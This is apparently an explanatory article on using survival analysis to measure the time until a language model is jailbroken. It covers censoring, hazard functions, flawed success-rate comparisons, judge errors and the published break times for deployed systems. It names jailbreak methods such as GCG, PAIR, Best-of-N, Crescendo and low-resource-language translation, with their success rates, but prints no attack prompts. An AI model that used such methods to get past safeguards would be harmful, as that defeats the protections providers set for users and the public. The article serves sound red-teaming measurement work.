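# Time until jailbreak: survival analysis of deployed language models and the limits of Harrell's C-index

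## Attack records and the basic terms of survival analysis

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death, a machine's breakdown or a borrower's default. Much of it exists to handle incomplete records. When a medical study ends, some patients are still alive, and the researcher knows only that their deaths will come after their last visit. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have applied these methods to large language models. In studies of attacks on these models, the event is the first forbidden answer, and time is usually measured in attempts. Many attacks stop before the model gives such an answer, so their records are incomplete in the same way.

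### Jailbreaks, red-teaming and the attack success rate

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for instructions to build a weapon, and often add filters. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce output these safeguards should prevent. Official definitions are based on the attacker's purpose. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write of prompts "designed to bypass safeguards". Under either wording, an attempt still counts as jailbreaking if the model refuses. Measuring the time until a jailbreak requires an event that marks the end of that time, so here the word means an attack that worked.

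Red-teaming is the organised search for such weaknesses, usually on the developer's behalf and often with an attacker's methods. Red-teamers, who may be people or other language models, pick a forbidden output and try different ways to get it. An attack run is a series of attempts to get one forbidden output from one model, and its budget is the maximum number of attempts the testers allow. The run ends in failure at the first response that a human or automated judge marks as a successful jailbreak. "Failure" always refers to the model's defences, even when the attacker has succeeded.

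The usual summary of a batch of runs is the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the model fails within the budget. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rate counts goals reached rather than attacks that succeeded. If the model refuses a request 89 times and answers on the 90th attempt, that counts as one full success.

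The rate therefore depends heavily on the budget. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that for p = 0.01 the rate is 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90. They also observed the effect in Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. When they sent it 50 undisguised harmful requests once each, none of their three automated judges marked any answer as a success. When they sent each request 100 times without altering it, the rate rose to 50% under one judge, a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was, though some of the responses were incoherent or off topic.

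Published comparisons of attacks do not always account for how many responses each attack gets per request. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one in which a new attack scored 89% and an established one scored 31%, but the new attack had 392 responses per request in which to succeed and the established one had a single response. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

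Equal budgets solve that problem, but the success rate still ignores how many attempts it took to break each model. With a budget of 20 attempts, a model that fails on attempt 3 and a model that fails on attempt 20 both count as broken, and the rate is the same for both. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) uses almost this example to argue that the two models offer quite different security. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) objects that a yes-or-no success rate ignores the money and effort an attack takes.

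### What an attack record contains

An analyst stores timing data for each run. Let T be the attempt at which the model would first fail if the attack went on forever (T may be infinite), and let C be the last attempt the testers were prepared to make.

- The observed time t is the smaller of T and C.
- The failure indicator δ equals 1 if T ≤ C, meaning that the testers saw the failure, and 0 if they stopped with the model unbroken.
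- The covariates x are features of the run that might matter, such as the language of the attack, the topic of the request or the version of the model.

*Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate survival models, represents data as the same triples of covariates, observed time and indicator. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) applies this representation to language models, with a limit on the number of generated responses replacing the end of a clinical trial.

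A run with δ = 0 is right-censored, meaning that observation stopped before a failure. We know only that T lies beyond the last attempt, to the right on a time line. The record is still informative. For example, a run censored after ten attempts shows that the model did not fail on any of those ten.

When failures are rare, nearly every record in a dataset can be censored. Davidov and colleagues give the example of a prompt that draws an unsafe response once in a million generations and is tested with ten. The chance of seeing an unsafe response in those ten is about 1 in 100,000. A classifier trained on the resulting labels would learn that the prompt is safe, whereas the censored record shows only that the first unsafe response takes more than ten generations.

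The same bookkeeping works for events other than jailbreaks. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to agents, which are models that act over many steps. The event is the first step at which an agent ends its episode by making a claim, and an agent that never does so is recorded as censored at step 20.

Now take eight attack runs on one model, invented for illustration, with a budget of ten attempts.

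| Run | Observed time t | Failure indicator δ | What is certain about T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | T = 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | T = 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | T > 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | T = 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | T > 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | T = 8 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 | T > 10 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | T > 10 |

Runs 7 and 8 used up the budget. Runs 3 and 5 stopped early, perhaps because a session timed out or the testers had to move on. Whether an analyst can treat these early stops as ordinary censoring depends on why they happened. For now, we assume the reason was unrelated to how close the model was to being jailbroken. The table omits covariates because the first calculations do not need them.

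### The survival function and the hazard

Two functions describe how failures spread over the attempts. The survival function S(t) is the probability that a run has not failed by attempt t:

S(t) = P(T > t), with S(0) = 1.

When every run gets the full budget of K attempts, the attack success rate estimates 1 − S(K). This is one point on a curve, and the rest of the curve shows the timing of jailbreaks, which the rate leaves out.

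The hazard h(t) is the probability of failing at attempt t, given no failure before it:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t).

Attempts are counted in whole numbers, and for such data *Survival prediction models* describes the hazard as "a conditional probability rather than a rate". The hazard therefore always lies between 0 and 1. Textbooks often define it as a rate over a vanishingly short interval, which suits time measured in days or years.

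Each function determines the other. A run can reach attempt t only if it has survived the first t − 1, which has probability S(t − 1). The definition of conditional probability then gives

h(t) = P(T = t) / S(t − 1).

The probability of failing exactly at attempt t is also the amount by which the survival function drops there, P(T = t) = S(t − 1) − S(t). Substituting this and rearranging,

S(t) = S(t − 1) × (1 − h(t)).

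The same step applies to S(t − 1), then to S(t − 2), and so on back to S(0) = 1. What remains is a product over every attempt u from 1 to t:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

To survive ten attempts, a model must survive the first and then each later attempt in turn. If the hazards at the first three attempts are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the probability of surviving all three is S(3) = 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.684, so about 32% of runs fail within three attempts. If the hazard is a constant p, then S(t) = (1 − p)^t, which is the formula that gives the rise from 1% to 60%.

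Unlike the earlier formula, the product does not require attempts to be independent or equally likely to succeed, because it only applies the definition of conditional probability repeatedly. This matters for jailbreaks because a competent attacker reads each refusal and changes the next attempt, so the hazard at attempt 6 may well depend on what happened in attempts 1 to 5.

The shape of the hazard can matter in practice. For example, one model might fail on the first attempt in half of all runs and never afterwards, while another has a steady hazard of 6.7% per attempt. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 50%. If the provider suspends any account after three suspicious attempts, the first model still fails in 50% of runs, but the second fails in about 19%. The suspension rule therefore prevents more than half of the second model's failures and none of the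 first's, which could not be predicted from the two success rates alone.

### Why the unbroken runs have to stay in the data

The unbroken runs have no failure time. Two simple ways to handle them are to drop them and average the rest, or to keep them and pretend that each failed at its last attempt. With only eight runs, we can check whether either method is consistent with the records.

Runs 1, 2 and 4 had failed by attempt 6, and runs 5, 6, 7 and 8 had not. Run 3 is uncertain because its testers stopped after attempt 4, so the true number of failures by attempt 6 is three or four out of eight. By attempt 10, four runs are known to have failed and runs 3 and 5 are uncertain, so the true number is between four and six. Each censored run would fail no earlier than the attempt after its last, so the eight failure times add up to at least 52 and average at least 6.5.

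| | Range the records allow | Unbroken runs dropped | Unbroken runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed by attempt 6 | 37.5% to 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| Failed by attempt 10 | 50% to 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean attempts to failure | 6.5 or more | 4.5 | 6.0 |

Every figure in the last two columns falls outside the possible range and makes the model look weaker than it is. If unbroken runs are dropped, the average includes only runs that failed within the budget, so with ten attempts it can never exceed ten, however strong the model. Counting unbroken runs as failures records three breaks that never happened, one at attempt 4 and two at attempt 10. The two at attempt 10 are in the runs where the model held out longest.

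Another, less obvious mistake is to compute the plain success rate, 4 out of 8. This treats runs 3 and 5 as if they had withstood all ten attempts, when they faced only four and six. The result, 50%, is the lowest possible value, so here the error makes the model look more resistant. *How to assess success of treatment when using multiple doses*, a medical paper, covers a similar problem in which researchers can count time in doses. It concludes that the bias in the raw proportion grows with the share of censored cases.

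Topol sent 60 harmful prompts to each of three small open models, repeating each prompt word for word until it succeeded or ten attempts had passed. The summary table gives Llama 3.2 a median time to jailbreak of 2 attempts, yet 90% of the prompts never broke that model. The median over all 60 prompts must therefore be more than ten attempts, and the listed value can describe only the six prompts that succeeded. Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model, has the same listed median, although 52% of the prompts broke it. Its survival estimates, 0.57 after five attempts and 0.48 after ten, put its median over all 60 prompts between attempts 6 and 10. The two models look equally resistant if only the listed medians are compared, but the survival estimates in the same table, which include the prompts that never succeeded, clearly separate them.

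### Three different questions

With the records in this form, people ask three things of them, and the answers call for different tools.

The Kaplan–Meier curve is the standard tool for measuring how long a model resists attack across a group of runs. It estimates S(t) and includes censored runs for as long as they lasted. Talokar and colleagues plot 1 − S(t) instead and call it a discovery curve. For a single new prompt, Davidov and colleagues calculate a lower predictive bound, which is a number of responses that the prompt will survive with a stated probability.

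The hazard is the natural quantity for studying which features change the risk. Cox regression estimates the hazard ratio, which is the factor by which a feature multiplies the hazard. Talokar and colleagues use Cox regression to compare attack languages. Their model lets each harmful request have its own level of difficulty, so that a batch of easy requests in one language is not mistaken for an effect of the language.

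We can ask how good a predictor of failure is only once someone has built one. Such a predictor is a statistical model that takes the covariates of a run and returns a risk score or a probability of failure. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) fits predictors for a different kind of failure, in which a model stops being consistent over a long conversation. The predictors sorted conversations into risk groups. The median conversation broke down after a little over 4 rounds in the high-risk group and after roughly 8 rounds, the end of the observation period, in the low-risk group.

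Harrell's C-index, which scores how often a predictor puts runs in the right order of failure, addresses only this third question, and only partly. Lillelund and colleagues stress that it checks the ranking and not the predicted times or probabilities. It evaluates the predictor and does not measure how strong the attacked model is. If every time in the eight-run table were multiplied by a thousand, the first failure would come at attempt 2,000 instead of attempt 2 and the model would be much harder to break, but the C-index would be the same as long as the risk scores did not change.

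## What is timed and what counts as a failure

The calculations so far measured time in attempts and relied on being able to tell when the model had failed. In practice, testers have to choose what to measure until failure, such as attempts, hours or dollars, and which response counts as the failure. These choices can change whether a model looks strong or weak.

### Possible clocks

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. When testers resend an unchanged request, as Nguyen and colleagues did with Llama 2, the obvious unit of time is the attempt. Most attackers change something between attempts, and then it matters what counts as one unit.

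Some attacks work towards the forbidden request over a whole conversation. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, put five of these attacks into a common framework. They note that the early turns often only set up a harmless-looking context, so the hazard at those turns is close to zero whatever the model. Counting turns can also understate the attacker's effort, because an attacker may replace a refused message with another and so have sent ten queries by turn three. Counting strategies, meaning whole plans for a conversation, is even coarser than counting turns.

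Queries to the target are easier to compare. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) favour counting them because every attack on a model with hidden internals has to query it, and anyone can count the queries. Providers also limit queries and may suspend accounts that send suspicious ones. But a query count leaves out the work an attacker does elsewhere. In their tests, the attack that needed the fewest queries, 3.9 per request on average, made heavy use of a separate model to prepare each query.

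In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead measure computing work, adding up the arithmetic operations performed by the target, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge. The idea comes from computer security, where a system's "work factor" is the effort needed to break it. An objection from He and colleagues is that outsiders can only guess how many operations a closed commercial model uses.

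Tests by people usually measure effort in hours or money, and both depend heavily on who does the testing. Calendar days since release depend on how many people are trying. A hundred people working separately for a day do as much searching as one person in a hundred days, and a model with few users may go months without being jailbroken because hardly anyone has attacked it.

Two models in the results of Ehghaghi and colleagues rank in one order by failure rate and in the opposite order by the computation needed to break them. The attack on both was GCG, an automated method that needs access to the model's weights, run for up to ten steps per request. Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, failed on 73% of requests. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a smaller model with extra safety training, failed on 67%, so it looks slightly stronger. But the larger model took more than twice as much computation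 to break. The attack needed an average of 400 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate on it, compared with 189 trillion on the smaller model.

These figures compare the share broken by step ten with the effort needed to break half, so they differ in more than the unit of time. But changing the unit alone could reverse the ranking. Suppose half of the runs against model A fail by step 4 and half of those against model B by step 6, and that each step uses 100 units of compute on A and 50 on B. Half of the runs have then failed by 400 units for A and 300 for B, so A is stronger by compute even though B is stronger by steps.

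The compute clock is awkward for comparing models of different sizes, because each GCG step runs the target more than a hundred times and each run of a larger model takes more compute. A larger model therefore appears more resistant even if it breaks after the same number of steps. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the compute needed to break half the requests rose 20-fold between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models they tested, but the largest is about 15 times the size of the smallest. Model size probably explains most of that rise, though some of the added resistance is real, since the share of requests broken by step ten fell from 99% to 73%.

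How to measure the time until a jailbreak depends on the purpose. A provider that suspends accounts after a few suspicious queries needs to know how many queries an attack takes. An attacker who has downloaded the weights pays only for computing, and nobody monitors the queries.

### Budgets and costs in the 2026 comparisons

Even with one clock, the ranking of attacks can depend on when testers stop the clock. A study by He and colleagues tested 11 attacks, most of them with up to 100 queries per request. Against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an attack called TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five queries, while Best-of-N, which keeps sampling random variations of the prompt, had succeeded on 43.5%. After 100 queries, Best-of-N was ahead, 96.0% to 91.5%. They therefore recommend publishing the success rate at every query budget, which amounts to plotting 1 − S(t).

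They also report the average number of queries per request, counting each unbroken run as the full 100. This is a fair average of the queries spent, but it is easy to misread as an average time to failure. Best-of-N broke 54.5% of requests to GPT-4o and averaged 64.2 queries. The unbroken runs contribute 45.5 queries to that average, so the successful ones averaged about 34. Another attack never broke one of OpenAI's open models, so its average there is exactly 100.0, the query budget.

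Zhang and colleagues tested multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests under two budgets. The larger budget allowed up to 50 interactions and kept each attack's original settings. The smaller one allowed ten interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Against GPT-5, the success rate of XTeaming, which can restart with a new strategy, fell from 56.6% under the larger budget to 31.8% under the smaller one. Crescendo, which keeps to a fixed strategy, went from 24.1% to 24.8%. XTeaming's lead shrank from 32 points to 7, so most of it came from the extra searching.

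Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna, an older open model, reversed when each could produce at most five responses per request. An attack that rewrites requests had led one that wraps them in fiction by 64% to 32%, but under the limit it trailed by 16% to 66%. They had also cut the rewriting attack's parallel searches from five to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole change.

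A different approach is to build the cost into the success rate. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, give each run a score of

max(0, δ − c(k/N)²),

where δ is the failure indicator, k is the number of queries after the first, N is the largest number allowed and c sets the size of the penalty. They use c = 0.2. An unbroken run scores 0, a success on the first query scores 1, and a success on the last possible query scores 0.8. The average over all requests is the cost-aware success rate.

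The penalty depends on the budget, N, as well as the number of queries. A success after ten extra queries loses 0.05 if N is 20 but 0.0003 if N is 250. The two iterative attacks that Menon and Cheng tested have these budgets, so their scores are not on the same scale.

The results also contain less information about timing than the formula suggests. For PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps revising the prompt, the success rates on three models were 17%, 31% and 60%, and the cost-aware rates were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%. Each cost-aware rate is exactly four-fifths of the success rate, which is what the formula gives if every success counts as having used the whole budget. Menon and Cheng confirm that PAIR ran through all 20 iterations. For GCG, they recorded the step at which the attack's internal measure of progress was best, which need not be the step at which the model first gave a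 forbidden answer. Survival analysis would need the time of that first answer for both attacks, but it would not need a penalty constant.

### How the judge defines the event

A failure time is only as good as the judgement that ended the run. Researchers rarely read every response, so most leave the decision to an automated judge. Nguyen and colleagues compared three:

- a keyword check that counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success,
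- a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers,
- a language model that rates how specific and convincing the answer is.

The results differed most for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Across 150 combinations of request and model, its success rate was 96.0% under the keyword check, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the language model. The attack ranked first of eight under the keyword check and the classifier, and last under the language model. When the researchers read 50 of the final responses from Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

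Neither the classifier nor the language model is always the stricter judge, so analysts cannot simply correct for strictness. For the fiction-based attack, the classifier gave a success rate of 0% and the language model gave 37.3%. For the repeated requests to Llama 2, the language model gave 50%, the classifier 80% and the keyword check 100%. An informal reading by the researchers put that figure at about 42%.

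Zhang and colleagues tried requiring three judges to agree. Against GPT-4o, this cut the success rate of one attack, FITD, from 86.8% to 17.6%, while Crescendo's fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%. With both unanimous judges and the tight budget, Crescendo ranked first on three of the four target models. Under the original conditions, it had ranked fourth of five on GPT-4o. Unanimous judges can still be wrong, and requiring unanimity can exclude real failures that one judge misses.

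Judge errors are particularly damaging to timing data because testers usually stop at the first recorded success. Suppose the judge wrongly marks a share f of harmless responses as failures, independently each time. The chance that it wrongly ends a run of harmless responses within K attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^K, the same formula used earlier for repeated attempts. For f = 1%, this is 9.6% within ten attempts, 39.5% within 50 (as Nguyen and colleagues calculate) and 63% within 100. If the errors cluster on certain requests, they affect fewer runs but make those requests look reliably breakable.

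The same reasoning gives the hazard that an analyst would record. Let h be the true chance of a forbidden answer at an attempt, and r the share of such answers that the judge recognises. Then

recorded hazard = r × h + f × (1 − h).

With a perfect r of 1 and f at 1%, a model with a true hazard of 0.1% has a recorded hazard of about 1.10%. A model ten times as resistant, with a true hazard of 0.01%, has a recorded hazard of about 1.01%. The two models would be almost impossible to tell apart, and most of their recorded failures would be the judge's mistakes. A judge that is accurate enough for models that are easy to jailbreak may therefore be useless for more resistant ones.

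A missed failure has the opposite effect, since the run goes on and the record shows a later failure or none. If testers have saved all the responses, they can find the true first failure afterwards. A false positive is harder to repair because the later attempts never took place. Testers who spot the mistake know only that the model survived up to that attempt, so at most they can change the record from a failure to a censored run.

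When an attack uses the judge to decide what to try next, the search may find responses that score well but are no use to an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their language-model judge helped run two of the attacks it evaluated, and they recommend a separate judge for the final count.

### What deployment adds

A laboratory study of an open model usually tests a fixed set of weights, so someone who repeats it next year with the same settings should get about the same distribution of failure times. A deployed system is a service, and the model is only one part of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes filters that catch harmful outputs before the user sees them, and efforts to detect and ban malicious users. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results for commercial models may reflect such safeguards as well as the models themselves.

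Providers can change these safeguards without changing the product's name. If an attacker sends 50 queries before an update and 50 after it, the run's record describes neither version. A ban ends the run in response to the attack, so it is a competing event rather than ordinary censoring.

Attackers also learn from one another. In one test the institute broke a model in ten minutes by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. The ten minutes exclude the time spent discovering the weakness in the first place. Once a method is public, many runs can fail in quick succession for the same reason, and an analyst who treated them as independent would be far too confident in the result. Providers can also use the public information to block the method for everybody. The institute points out that this does not work for open-weight models, because the developer no longer controls the copies.

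A frozen-model test therefore measures only how one version responds to one attack procedure, so it cannot predict how long a live service will run before it is jailbroken. It can still be the better experiment for comparing two models or two attacks, since nothing else changes during the test.

### Published times for deployed systems

For a commercial system, the closest measure to a failure time is usually the number of hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many malicious requests. This is harder to achieve than getting one forbidden answer. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart and reported the expert time for each. For later systems, the technology news site The Decoder reports the institute's time for GPT-5.5. The security company Penligent describes its tests of GPT-5.6, based on OpenAI's system card, the safety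 document that accompanies a release.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures attackers' spending instead of time. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

| System | Published result | Survival record | Source |
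|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of the two models, biological misuse | 10 minutes | t = 10 minutes, δ = 1 | UK AI Security Institute |
| Later of the two models, biological misuse | Over 7 hours | t just over 7 hours, δ = 1 | UK AI Security Institute |
| GPT-5.5, cyber misuse | 6 hours | t = 6 hours, δ = 1 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 before launch, cyber misuse | Broken in every round, sometimes within hours | δ = 1, exact t unknown | Penligent |
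| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Each broken for under $300 | t below $300, δ = 1 | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Held | t = amount spent, δ = 0 | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |

The two censored records need care because models from both families that held in FAR.AI's test had failed elsewhere. On 10 July 2026, nearly three weeks before FAR.AI published its results, Kahn (2026) reported in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'...* that the institute had jailbroken GPT-5.6. The article compared the severity of those jailbreaks with that of earlier ones that had led to export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. The attackers may have differed in skill, or the defences may have changed between tests. According to Penligent, OpenAI fixed the specific attacks that the institute had reported before launch.

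The institute's testers also worked under unusual conditions. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and switched off some protections and enforcement so that they could examine parts of the system separately. An outsider would probably take longer. After the institute jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours, OpenAI updated the safeguards, and the institute could not verify the final version. The six-hour figure may therefore apply to a configuration that customers never used.

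These records are far too few for a survival curve. A curve drawn from a single run that failed at seven hours would stay at 1 until then and drop straight to 0. If the hazard per hour were constant, the 95% confidence interval for the mean time to failure from that run would be about 2 to 280 hours. Two systems with the same constant hazard would have failure times at least 40-fold apart in about 5% of such pairs. The improvement between the institute's two models is probably real, because the later model required a new attack, while a public one was enough for the earlier model. But the two failure times alone are weak evidence for it.

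Analysts also cannot simply pool the available times, because the resulting curve would mostly reflect which systems and topics the testers chose. Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. For a single model, he gives about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different providers ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

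Larger efforts do not necessarily produce better timing data. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. These searches provide survival data only if each has a recorded start, end and outcome. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports significantly better resistance than GPT-5.6 Sol and says that it retested the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Retesting shows whether old jailbreaks still work but does not measure how long it takes to find a new one.

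Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, could supply many more runs, but people who find nothing have little reason to report their hours. A programme that keeps only the successful submissions discards its censored runs and will make the system look easier to break than it is. To estimate a survival curve, the organisers would have to log the time every participant spent on a fixed version of the system, including those who gave up.

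## When an unbroken attack run can be treated as censored

In the eight-run example, testers stopped runs 3 and 5 early, and the calculations assumed that their reasons were unrelated to how close the model was to breaking. Survival methods need this assumption because they use the runs that continue to estimate what would have happened in the runs that stopped. If 20% of the continuing runs fail at the next attempt, the analysis assumes that 20% of the stopped runs would have failed there too.

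### Three ways for a run to stop

Lillelund and colleagues distinguish three possible relationships between the failure time T and the censoring time C. Under random censoring the two are independent, so runs that stop at a given attempt have the same prospects as runs that continue. A fixed limit of ten attempts meets this condition because C is always 10, whatever T may be. But the limit has to be fixed in advance, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety evaluations, recommends choosing attempt budgets before the evaluation, not after seeing a favourable result. A team that watches its results and ends every run at attempt 12 because the success rate looks good there has not used a fixed limit, even though all the records end at the same number.

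Under conditionally independent censoring, C may depend on recorded features of the run, but it is independent of T among runs with the same features. For example, a team might decide beforehand to allow five attempts for biology requests and ten for hacking requests. Davidov and colleagues rely on this condition, so they can set a different limit for each prompt before sampling begins, but they can't change the limit based on the model's responses.

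The analyst then has to account for the type of request. Suppose there are 100 biology runs and 100 hacking runs, with hazards of 1% and 10% per attempt respectively. If every run had ten attempts, about 37% of the 200 would fail. But only hacking runs remain after attempt 5, so an analyst who pools the two types applies the 10% hazard to both from then on and estimates about 54%. Analysing the types separately avoids this error, but it still cannot show what the biology runs would have done at attempts 6 to 10, because none of them got that far.

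Censoring is dependent if C and T are related even among runs with the same recorded features. This typically happens when a tester gives up because the model looks strong. Suppose all the requests in the same 200 runs are of one type, and the two halves differ only in how firmly the model refuses. The testers notice the firmness, drop the firm half after attempt 5 and do not record why. The analyst again gets 54% instead of 37%, but now has no recorded feature that separates the halves.

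Dependent censoring can also make a model look stronger than it is. The blogger dlscience argues in *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* that attackers may save their strongest methods for more capable models. When an attacker finds a promising method and puts it aside, the run is recorded without a failure just when one was likely.

Technical faults are not always harmless either. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that some models timed out or crashed on long, complex jailbreak prompts in preliminary tests. The researchers excluded those models, but 18 to 31 of the 73 prompts still timed out on each model they kept. If longer prompts are also more effective, the timeouts removed the most dangerous cases. On the smallest Llama 3.2 model, 7 of the 42 completed prompts (17%) worked. The success rate for all 73 could be anywhere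 from 10% to 52%, depending on how many of the 31 missing prompts would have worked.

### Why the records cannot settle the question

Suppose testers start 100 runs with a limit of two attempts each. At attempt 1, 20 runs end in a jailbreak and the testers abandon another 40. The remaining 40 go on to attempt 2, and 20 of them end in a jailbreak. The overall jailbreak rate depends on what would have happened in the abandoned runs.

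| Assumption about the 40 abandoned runs | Would have failed at attempt 2 | Share of all runs failing by attempt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same prospects as the runs that continued | 20 | 60% |
| The model was too strong for all of them | 0 | 40% |
| All were about to succeed | 40 | 80% |

All three assumptions fit the records perfectly. A million runs would make the observed percentages more precise but would not rule out any of the three.

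Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that for animals exposed to several causes of death, a model with independent failure times can exactly reproduce any observed pattern of deaths. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the times are independent.

In Tsiatis's example, there are two causes of death, and the probability that their failure times exceed t₁ and t₂ is

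exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂).

The last term makes the two times dependent. If only the first cause existed, the probability of surviving to age t would be exp(−0.1t), which is 37% at age 10. An analyst who assumes independence gets exp(−0.1t − 0.01t²), which is 14% at age 10. The analyst could not detect this error from the data.

Covariates can sometimes overturn Tsiatis's result. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which they do, but only for models that assume a particular form for the covariates' effect. Otherwise, Lillelund and colleagues list a few options. Analysts can vary the assumed dependence to see whether their conclusions change, or report the whole range that the data allow (40% to 80% in the example above). They can also choose a copula, a function that specifies how two random times depend on each other,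 although the data usually cannot confirm that choice.

Testers who control the experiment can do better by resuming some of the abandoned runs. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) study AI agents whose users may stop them before they finish a task. They propose continuing a random share of the stopped runs in a sandbox and weighting each by one divided by its chance of selection. In the example, testers could pick 10 of the 40 abandoned runs at random, so each counts as four. If five of the 10 fail at attempt 2, testers would estimate that 20 of the 40 would have failed there. The random draw is unrelated to T by design, so testers don't have to assume anything about why they gave up. For jailbreaks, this works only if testers can resume the run against the same version of the model.

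### What "informative censoring" means

Any censored run is informative in the everyday sense, because it shows some resistance. Topol uses "informative" in this sense in the sentence "This censoring is informative", which describes runs in which the model resisted every attempt.

In statistics, censoring is informative when stopping is related to the unseen failure time, for example when testers abandon the hardest runs. The training company Statistical Horizons warns that censoring may be informative whenever the investigator does not control when it happens, and that this can bias the results. Topol stopped every unbroken run after ten attempts, so its censoring was uninformative in this sense. A reader who took the sentence in the statistical sense would wrongly conclude that the survival curves were biased.

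### Bans, patches and withdrawals

If the provider bans the attacker, patches the weakness or withdraws the model, the run can no longer end in a jailbreak of that version. Statisticians call these competing events, as distinct from censoring, which only ends the observation. Whether an event counts as competing depends on the attacker's options. If the attacker can open a new account and carry on, a ban merely interrupts the run.

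When bans are a competing event, there are two risks to estimate. The net probability, in Tsiatis's terms, is the risk of a jailbreak if there were no bans. It describes the strength of the model itself and matters if attackers have plenty of accounts. The crude probability is the risk under the bans that actually happen, and it describes the service as a whole.

Treating a banned run as censored can estimate what the risk would be without bans, but only if bans are unrelated to how close the run was to success. That is doubtful because providers ban accounts for suspicious behaviour, which may be more common among skilled attackers or among clumsy ones. Patches raise the same problem, since a provider is most likely to fix a weakness that attackers have begun to exploit. Censoring is easier to justify when a provider withdraws an old model on a date announced months earlier, because this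 is closer to the ordinary end of a study.

The risk under actual bans needs no such assumption about the bans. The cumulative incidence function F(t) is the probability that a run ends in a jailbreak by attempt t, without a ban first. Let j(t) and b(t) be the probabilities that a run still going is jailbroken or banned at attempt t, and let U(t) be the probability that it is still going afterwards. Then U(0) = 1 and

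U(t) = U(t − 1) × (1 − j(t) − b(t)),

F(t) = U(0) × j(1) + U(1) × j(2) + … + U(t − 1) × j(t).

Each term is the probability of reaching an attempt multiplied by the probability of a jailbreak on that attempt. The Aalen–Johansen estimator replaces j(t) and b(t) with the shares observed among runs that started attempt t. Runs that stop for unrelated reasons are not counted in later attempts.

In an invented example with 100 runs and a limit of three attempts, ten sessions time out after attempt 1 for reasons unrelated to the attack.

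| Attempt t | Runs starting | Jailbroken | Banned | U(t − 1) | Added to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

An estimated 28% of runs end in a jailbreak within three attempts (Aalen–Johansen). A plain count gives 25%, which is too low because ten of the runs timed out early.

An analyst who treats bans as censoring uses only the jailbreak hazards, which are 10%, 20% and 20%. The survival estimate is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576, so 42.4% of runs appear to end in a jailbreak, about 1.5 times the actual 28%. The estimate is too high because it treats banned runs as if they continued and were jailbroken at the same rate as the others, when a ban ends the run. Estimating the share of bans in the same way, with jailbreaks treated as censoring, gives 60.8%. The two shares add up to 103%, although no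 run can end both ways.

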